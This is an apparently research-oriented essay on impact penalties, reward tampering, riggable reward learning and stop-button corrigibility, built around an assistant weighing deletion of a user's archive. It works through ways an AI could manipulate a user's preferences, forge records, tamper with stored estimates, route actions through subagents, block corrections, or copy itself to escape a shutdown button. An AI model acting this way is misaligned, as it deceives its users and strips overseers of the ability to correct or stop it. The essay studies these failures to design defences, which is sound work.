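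The penalty uses the distance mentioned earlier, which values the items $x_t$ that a user chose by both her actual preferences $u_t$ and her reference preferences $u_t^{\text{safe}}$:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\top} u_t - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

The distance is large when the user enjoys what she chooses but wouldn't have enjoyed it with her reference preferences. The researchers penalised two such distances, one from her initial preferences and one from those she would have had with the random recommender. This amounts to rewarding the recommender for the value of her choices according to her current preferences and both reference sets, and the researchers gave all three equal weight.

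The next table compares recommenders trained by reinforcement learning with and without the penalty. The "true" columns use the simulation's actual rules (oracle access). The "estimated" columns use the learned model to evaluate the same two recommenders.

| Preferences that value the choices | No penalty, true | No penalty, estimated | Penalty, true | Penalty, estimated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
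| Held at the time | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| With a random recommender | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |

With oracle access, the penalty cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30 per cent. The value of users' choices rose from −0.08 to 6.21 when measured by their initial preferences, and from −1.09 to 4.57 when measured by their reference preferences. The penalised recommender was trained to improve these measures, so the gains show that the training worked, but not that the preference shifts it avoided were bad for anyone.

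The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly overvalued the choices of the one without a penalty, estimating their value by users' reference preferences at 2.05 when the true value was −1.09. The estimated distance from the reference was $5.58 - 2.05 = 3.53$, less than half the true distance of 8.58. For the penalised recommender, the estimated distance was 1.54 and the true distance was 0.71. So the model did worst at measuring large shifts, possibly because its training data contained few of them.

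A correct ranking is enough to choose between two finished recommenders, but an impact penalty must also be the right size, because the designer weighs it against the task reward. If the penalty is half its proper size, manipulation may still increase an assistant's total reward. In this simulation, though, the learned model was good enough for training. A penalised recommender trained entirely on simulated choices from the learned model scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 by the simulation's true rules, close to the results with oracle access.

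The procedure depends heavily on the choice model. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates held up fairly well when they deliberately used a somewhat wrong choice model, and that a worse model predicted users' choices less accurately. Poor predictions can therefore warn a designer that the choice model is wrong, but they won't reveal every error, because different preferences can lead to identical choices. Carroll and colleagues didn't run the full procedure for inferring one user's initial preferences. A random recommender always offers the same mix of items, so they could instead train the network to output the reference preferences directly.

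They acknowledge that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways, and that they set up the simulation to make manipulation advantageous. They also use "preferences" to mean momentary tastes, which may differ from what a person wants in the long run.

No published work seems to have tested this penalty on real users. *SimUSER* (2025) simulates users with a language model. When a recommender offered only action and horror films, 50 simulated users came to rate those genres more highly, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. This resembles a known effect of repeated exposure in people, but it may only reflect what the language model has learned about them. The paper calls for more validation.

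*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) provides a better example of how to validate such a model. It checks a model of how recommendations affect viewing on Netflix against a randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles of one kind, such as films or unscripted shows. The experiment concerned what people chose to watch rather than whether their tastes changed, but a designer could check a model of preferences in a similar way, by having the model predict a control group's survey answers before anyone sees them.

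### When an interval is enough

The procedures won't agree on one number for Dana, but the designer may not need one. Suppose they give the following results:

| Procedure | Estimate of Dana's reference weight |
| --- | --- |
| Her answers before deployment, with two wordings | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| The same answers, minus the control group's drift of 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Her current 0.1, plus twelve messages at 0.04 to 0.06 each | 0.58 to 0.82 |
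| A learned model | 0.5 to 0.7 |

As in the earlier trial, these ranges have to describe Dana herself rather than the average user. If users' weights have a standard deviation of 0.2, individual users will commonly differ from the average by at least that much, however large the control group is.

A cautious designer can use the full range from 0.5 to 0.85. Dana then loses between 5 and 8.5 units if the assistant deletes the archive. If the deletion earns the assistant 4 units, its net score is between −4.5 and −1, so it should keep the archive whichever estimate is right. If the deletion earns 6 units, the net score is between −2.5 and +1, and the data don't determine whether the assistant should delete the archive.

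The margin in the first case is small. All four procedures use survey answers or assumptions about how choices express preferences, and they could share an error. If Dana's true weight were more than 0.1 below the bottom of the interval, deletion would be worthwhile even at 4 units.

An interval makes a preference-shift penalty harder to set. The designer might penalise only the distance from Dana's actual weight to the nearest end of the interval, to avoid penalising shifts that may not have happened. After the messages, that distance is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$ instead of 0.6. Persuading Dana and then deleting the archive scores $3 - 0.4k$, so $k$ must exceed 7.5 to prevent this, whereas a $k$ above 5 was enough when the reference weight was known to be 0.7.

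In the case where deletion is worth 6 units, the designer could value the archive at the top of the interval, which forbids the deletion, or collect more data. The decision is uncertain only because the interval extends below 0.6, and it does so mostly because of the learned model. Checking the model against the control group would therefore help more than surveying thousands of extra users. If the check raised the bottom of the interval to 0.62, deletion would score at most −0.2, and the assistant should keep the archive in this case too.

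## Keeping the agent from changing the preferences that score it

The assistant's score uses an estimate of Dana's reference weight, and the assistant may be able to influence the answers, records or models behind that estimate. Suppose the designer interviews Dana every month about what she would want if she had never used the assistant. If the assistant doesn't influence her, her answers imply a weight of 0.7, so the penalty for deleting the archive is 7. If it persuades her that she never cared much about old files, her answers imply 0.1 and the penalty falls to 1. Deleting the archive then scores +3 instead of −3. The designer adopted reference preferences so that the assistant couldn't raise its score by persuading Dana, but it still can if the estimate depends on answers it can influence.

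The preference-shift penalty fails in the same way. Dana's actual weight and her estimated reference weight are both 0.1 after the messages, so the measured shift is zero.

*Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a simpler case. A bot earns reward by giving access to users who type the right password. If the bot can send messages, it can harmlessly ask users for the password, but it can also tell every user the password and let them all in. The designer meant the password as evidence about the user, and it stops being evidence once the bot supplies it. Dana's answers have the same problem if the assistant has coached her.

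*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) discusses this as *feedback tampering*, in which an agent influences the feedback that trains or updates its reward function. In the paper's example, an agent in a small grid should bring diamonds to a goal area and leave rocks alone, but its reward settings wrongly favour rocks. Visiting the user corrects the settings. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets the most reward by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting everything.

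### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting to maximise it. In its running example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer, "banker" or "doctor", as its goal. Banking is easier, so the banker goal yields a reward of 10 and the doctor goal yields 1.

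Whether this counts as learning depends on what the child already believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Asking the mother | Asking the father | Type of learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Even odds | Even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
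| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Even odds | Even odds, with the same answer as the mother | Uninfluenceable |

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent can change the expected result through its actions. In the first row, the child picks its career by picking a parent. In the second row, it can't make banking more likely, but its choice of parent still decides its career whenever the parents disagree. In the third row, the answer is a fact about the family, and asking either parent just reveals it.

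Armstrong and colleagues define these properties for any agent. Let $h_n$ be the complete history of an agent's actions and observations, and let the learning process $\rho$ give each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ after that history. Averaging the reward functions by these probabilities gives an expected reward function $e_\rho(h_n)$. With $\xi$ for the agent's initial beliefs about its environment, the process is *unriggable* if, after any partial history $h_m$, the quantity

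$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. It is *uninfluenceable* if some rule $\eta$ assigns reward functions to environments $\mu$ so that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

On the right-hand side, the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. No such rule exists for the second row of the table. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the rule would have to assign that family banking when the child asks the mother and medicine when the child asks the father.

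A riggable process can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the child loses 1 unit by asking the mother, whichever career it ends up with. In the first row of the table, the child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet asking her is worse by both the banker goal and the doctor goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, and that any riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

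An agent can still influence an unriggable process to give itself an easier goal. In another example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent's goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal so that it wants its own side to lose. Each colour remains equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

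The same thing can happen to Dana. Suppose her archive is equally likely to be large or small. She would be attached to a large one and tell the interviewer 0.7, but would hardly care about a small one and would say 0.1. Deleting a large archive earns the assistant 6 units, and deleting a small one earns it 4. The assistant can swap the two answers on the form, which leaves the expected estimate at 0.4. If it doesn't swap them, it deletes only small archives and makes a net gain of 3 half of the time. Swapping them raises that gain to 5, because it then deletes only large archives. It therefore swaps the answers and deletes the archive only when she wants to keep it.

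### When unriggable learning is almost uninfluenceable

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, they can construct, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. The set of all deterministic environments, in which each sequence of actions has one fixed result, is always large enough.

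The new process may assign odd reward functions. For the child whose parents answer independently, if both parents would say "banker", it assigns one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it assigns half of each reward. A child who hears "banker" from the mother could be in either family, and the two families' rewards average to the banker reward.

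This doesn't make unriggable processes safe. The theorem preserves the agent's best behaviour, so the chess player still reverses its goal under the new process. The theorem shows that the two properties are hard to distinguish using expected rewards alone.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* suggests a more practical test: whether the process stays unriggable when the agent learns something new. In its version of the story, a ghost decides which career both parents will recommend. If the agent finds the ghost's diary, its expectations change equally for both parents. If the parents instead answer independently, learning what the mother will say gives the agent a reason to choose one parent over the other. In Dana's case, two interviewers might produce the same average estimate, so the assistant would have no reason to prefer either. Once it learns that one is in a hurry and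 tends to record low weights, it can gain by arranging for her to see that interviewer.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey guessed that uninfluenceable and unriggable processes differ in much the way that individual and average effects do. The agent's decision would have no effect in any individual case if the process were uninfluenceable, while in an unriggable process the effects would cancel out on average. The earlier trial of Dana's assistant likewise showed only an average effect.

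### Scoring by what someone would have written

Armstrong and colleagues give a construction that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. They illustrate it with three instructions to an agent about a reward function in an envelope:

- Maximise the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximise the reward that someone will write in this envelope an hour from now.
- Maximise the reward that someone would have written in this envelope an hour from now if we had not turned you on.

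The past reward function is uninfluenceable, provided the agent properly obeys the instruction. The future one is highly riggable, because the agent can write its own message. The hypothetical one is also uninfluenceable, because an agent that puts its own message in the envelope learns nothing about what someone would otherwise have written.

To build the general version, the designer fixes a default policy $\pi_0$, which plays the role of the reference policy discussed earlier. For each environment, the designer works out which histories $\pi_0$ would have produced and what the original learning process would have concluded from them:

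$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

The agent's real policy doesn't appear in this formula. In Dana's case, the designer replaces "the answers Dana gives in June" with "the answers Dana would have given in June if the assistant had stayed silent". The designer can still use the real answers, but only to the extent that they are good evidence of the hypothetical ones.

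Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a twelve-square grid. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching some money if its goal is banking, or 1 for reaching a stethoscope if its goal is medicine. It loses 0.1 every turn. It learns its goal by entering a parent's square, and the father is closer than the mother. A standard agent uses the first answer it gets, and treats the two goals as equally likely until then. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. The researchers trained each agent 1,000 times in each setting.

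| What the agent knows about the parents | Standard agent expects | Standard agent truly gets | Counterfactual agent gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

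In the first row, both agents can work out that the mother will say banker. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, but the standard agent has to visit her first because only her actual answer can change its goal. The detour lowers its score by 0.4.

In the second row, the standard agent avoids asking because either parent would give it the doctor goal, which earns little reward. If it asks nobody, its goal stays half banking and half medicine, so it takes the money and scores this as $5 - 0.1 = 4.9$. Under the doctor goal, the money is worth nothing and the agent has lost 0.1. Dana's assistant could behave the same way if the designer used a provisional weight of 0.3 until her first interview. Deleting the archive scores +1 at that weight, so an assistant that predicts she will answer 0.7 gets its highest score by deleting it before anyone asks her.

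In the third row, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The standard agent asks the father because he is closer, while the counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother. The gap between 2.45 and 5.0 depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother's answer as correct. The first two results don't depend on this decision, because in the first row going straight to the money scores higher than the detour under either goal, and in the second row the parents agree on medicine.

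These results are about learning a reward function, and applying them to impact penalties is an inference. Neither paper tests such a penalty, and Everitt and colleagues leave side effects to future work. The definitions apply fairly directly. Each reference weight $w$ gives a different total reward for deleting the archive, $4 - 10w$, so estimating $w$ means learning which of these reward functions to use. The reward functions can also depend on the complete history, including Dana's actual weight, so the definitions cover the preference-shift penalty too. The experiments apply less well because their agent had a simple world to learn and parents who always gave a definite answer, whereas a designer would have to estimate Dana's hypothetical answers from incomplete data.

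### Tampering with records and estimates

The envelope argument assumes that the agent pursues what someone would have written. A real system stores the designer's estimate of that in a file or program. If training rewards the agent according to the number stored there, the agent can gain by changing it from 0.7 to 0.1, even though it can't influence the reference weight as defined.

Everitt and colleagues describe a remedy that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, *current-RF optimisation*, where RF stands for reward function. The agent evaluates each plan with the reward function it has when it makes the plan. If the stored weight is 0.7, a plan to change it to 0.1 and delete the archive scores −3, because the agent still values the archive at 7 while planning. This removes the motive for changing the weight. But if the weight changes for some other reason, the agent uses the new one from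 then on.

The assistant could also leave the estimating program alone and give it false records, such as forged old emails in which Dana calls the archive junk. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the inputs to a reward function as a separate problem. In one of their grids, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera and collect reward for diamonds that aren't there.

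One solution is to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the raw records, as Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012. An assistant that had forged the emails would presumably believe that Dana didn't write them, so the emails wouldn't lower the estimate. But the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is difficult when they are spread through a large neural network. A designer can more easily keep a copy of the early records on a system the assistant can't write to. This protects the record of what Dana said before deployment, but not the later interviews or the control group's answers.

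Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption would fail if Dana could see her estimated weight on a settings page. She might take a figure of 0.1 as an expert judgement of what she wants and delete the archive herself. The assistant would then have a reason to lower the figure even if its penalty never used the new value.

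Finally, an uninfluenceable process can leave the agent with a motive to find out more about the overseer's preferences. Suppose deleting the archive earns 6 units, and Dana's reference weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.85. Deletion then scores either +1 or −2.5, so the assistant should leave the archive alone if it can't find out the weight. If it finds out first, it can delete the archive only when the weight is 0.5, for an average gain of 0.5 units. That is usually a good reason to ask Dana. However, Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to learn her preferences. The assistant could also read Dana's private diary, and neither penalty covers this unless the designer has included privacy in it.

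### Earlier influence and second systems

A reference can be safe from everything the assistant does after a certain date and still reflect what it did before. Suppose Dana used a trial version in May that lowered her weight from 0.7 to 0.5, and the designer recorded her preferences in June. The assistant can't change the record in July, but deleting the archive now scores −1 instead of −3. If deletion earned 6 units, it would score +1 instead of −1. The formal results don't rule this out, because they only cover what the agent does from its first action in the model onward. The designer has to exclude the trial's influence too, as with successive versions of the assistant.

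Earlier influence can also bias the model that estimates users' uninfluenced preferences. If the designer retrains it each year on users who have the assistant, its estimates gradually absorb the changes in their preferences. This can happen even if no assistant tampers with anything. The designer would limit the problem by keeping the control group's data separate and giving it priority when the model's estimates differ from it.

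The assistant could also persuade Dana through a second system. Suppose it asks a newsletter service to send her twelve articles about clutter, which lower her weight to 0.1. If the designer computes the counterfactual by deleting the assistant's own messages from the record, the articles are still there and the reference weight is 0.1. If the designer instead simulates a silent assistant from the start, nobody asks the service for articles and the reference weight is 0.7. The construction by Armstrong and colleagues requires the full simulation and a model that represents why the articles arrived. The assistant could make its role harder to trace by clicking on similar articles in Dana's account until the service started recommending them.

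An agent can get around penalties on its own abilities by using a subagent, as Armstrong also finds in *Subagents and impact measures*. The penalties based on Dana's reference weight have some protection against this, because they measure what happens to her and her archive. If a second system deletes the archive on the assistant's behalf, the loss is still 7. But the designer has to keep counting losses for long enough, because an assistant whose score is final at the end of the month could schedule the deletion for the day after.

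### Other reasons to manipulate the overseer

Even a reference that nobody can change removes only one motive for manipulation. Suppose deleting the archive earns the assistant 8 units and the penalty at the correct reference weight is 7, so deletion scores +1. Dana still holds a weight of 0.7 and will block the deletion if she notices it. The assistant therefore gains 1 unit by persuading her not to interfere, even though its messages don't reduce the penalty.

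*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a more extreme case. A designer can use a counterfactual to make an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. But the AI may still care about other human decisions, such as what people do in worlds where they try to press the button and it fails. They might use bombs instead, so the AI prefers a policy that prevents this, for example by psychologically manipulating them.

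As in the earlier shutdown example, a preference-shift penalty gives some protection. With a fixed reference of 0.7 and a penalty of 6 per unit of distance, an assistant that moves her to 0.1 loses 3.6 units, more than the 1 unit it gains from the deletion. It would still gain if it could distract her while the files were deleted, because her preferences would not change.

### Correcting a reference that the agent can't move

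If the assistant can't influence an estimate, Dana may not be able to correct it either. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if humans can modify a learning process at run time, it "will almost certainly be riggable". The agent can try to influence whoever makes the modification. They conclude that the designer must rigorously settle a great deal in advance, possibly including the meanings of terms like "asking" and "parent".

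Suppose the designer has mistakenly set Dana's reference weight at 0.3, and she could have it corrected to 0.7. The assistant expects to gain 1 unit by deleting the archive if the weight stays at 0.3, so it has a reason to stop her from complaining. Allowing only corrections that raise the weight wouldn't help, because those are the ones the assistant has a reason to prevent. If corrections can also lower the weight, it has a reason to persuade her to lower it. If no corrections are allowed, the mistake remains and the assistant can delete the archive straight away.

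A counterfactual reference is particularly bad at accounting for objections to the agent itself. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent may ignore a genuine update if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. For example, the assistant might rename thousands of Dana's photographs, and she might then tell the designer that the old names mattered to her. If the assistant had been silent, the names would have stayed the same and she would have had no reason to mention them. The reference therefore excludes her complaint, even though the complaint contains the information the designer was missing.

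Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise based on how an agent treats future changes to its own goal. A *TI-considering* agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) evaluates plans with its current reward function and may foresee that a correction would change its later behaviour. It then has a reason to prevent the correction, and in their grid it avoids the user. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as though its current reward function will also govern all its future actions. It has no reason to prevent a correction or to bring one about, and in the grid it neither avoids the user nor touches the reward settings.

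The compromise applies this indifference to the learning process as a whole. The agent uses an uninfluenceable process for now and plans as though nobody will ever replace it, but the designer can still replace it if the reference turns out to be wrong. Dana's assistant could therefore start with a reference weight of 0.3 and later accept a correction to 0.7, without ever having had a reason to stop her from asking for the change.

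This proposal seems the best available answer to the conflict, but it leaves some gaps. The assistant doesn't prepare for corrections, so it may delete the archive on Monday even if it can predict that the designer will raise the weight on Tuesday. It also has no reason to protect the correction mechanism from accidents. The person making the correction may also be wrong. If the assistant's messages have affected Dana as a side effect, she may sincerely ask the designer to lower her weight to 0.1, and the assistant will act on the new value. A designer could require someone who doesn't use the assistant to approve any reduction, but that person would need a way to tell whether Dana had learned something or been misled.

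### A counterfactual at the stop button

The pseudonymous writer tailcalled takes a different approach in *Stop button*. The proposal applies the counterfactual to what people do, while leaving them in control of whether the AI runs. Let $B$ measure whether someone presses the button and the AI shuts down, and let $V$ be the AI's original objective. The AI maximises

$$U = B_s + V_f$$

where the subscript $s$ refers to a world in which a person tries to press the button, and $f$ to one in which nobody does. In training, a simulation sets the person's wish to one or the other regardless of what the AI does.

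An AI that blocked the button would lower $B_s$, and one that pressed it without being asked would lower $V_f$. The AI gains nothing by persuading people, because the simulation has already determined what they want. During real use, the AI should treat people's behaviour as evidence about which of the two worlds it is in, and shut down if they try to press the button.

Dana's objections therefore still count under this proposal, even if the assistant's behaviour provoked them. A reference based on a silent assistant would exclude many of them. But the stop button offers no protection if the assistant has already persuaded Dana, by accident or otherwise, that she doesn't need to press it. Her archive would still be valued at 0.7 under the fixed reference.

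*Stop button* lists several faults in its own proposal. The AI might build an elaborate system to monitor whether people want to press the button. It would have a reason to keep people alive, possibly in terrible conditions, so that they could express their wishes. The threat of being stopped gives it no incentive to please anyone. The design is "not stable under delegation", because the AI may let people switch it off while its drones carry on with the plan. In the discussion of the proposal, Nate Soares pointed out that an AI could gain by building a copy with no connection to the button, pressing the button itself, and leaving the copy to pursue $V$. The author replied that preventing this was outside the proposal's scope and would need something like an impact measure.

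*A shutdown problem proposal* aims to cover this case. Its agent should want any agent it creates to respond to the button without manipulating the button, and to pass the same requirement on to any agents created later. The discussion leaves open whether a subagent could still lead to behaviour that influences the button.

Soares's other main objection was that the real world differs from the training simulations, because people's wishes aren't fixed in advance and people react to what the AI does. An AI that noticed this might conclude that its objective no longer determined how it should respond to them. The author thought the problem manageable for a stop button, because the AI would shut down at the first sign that someone wanted it to and so would have little time to notice the difference.

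In *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, the same author accepted that the objection is a strong challenge to extending the method. The example is an AI that plans food for a meetup. In each training episode, the designer randomly picks a food, the simulated participants spontaneously ask for it, and the AI earns reward if they get it. The AI therefore learns to treat requests as evidence about the chosen food. Real participants, though, might object to a dish on ethical grounds just after the AI has suggested it. If this happens repeatedly, the AI can infer that they are reacting to its suggestions. Given how it was trained, it would then treat such objections as revealing nothing about the chosen food, so it would have no reason to respect them.

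More training of the same kind doesn't easily solve this. Simulated participants will sometimes object just after a suggestion by coincidence, and the AI loses reward if it ignores them. But if this happens after one suggestion in ten, five coincidental objections in a row will occur in only one in 100,000 sequences of five suggestions. Training therefore barely penalises an AI that starts ignoring people at that point, although five objections in a row could easily occur at a real meetup. The author concluded that the approach gets "exponentially worse" when people need continuous control, and had found no solution that scaled.

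Dana's changing opinion of her archive is closer to the meetup than to the stop button, because she may revise it over months of conversation, often in response to something the assistant has said. A designer could therefore use a fixed reference weight for the archive and a separate stop button for correction. If Dana objects to something, she stops the assistant, and the designer revises the weight only while it is off. The button then has to convey only one decision, which is the case the method's author thinks it can handle. The designer would still have to make sure that stopping the assistant also stopped any other systems it had started.
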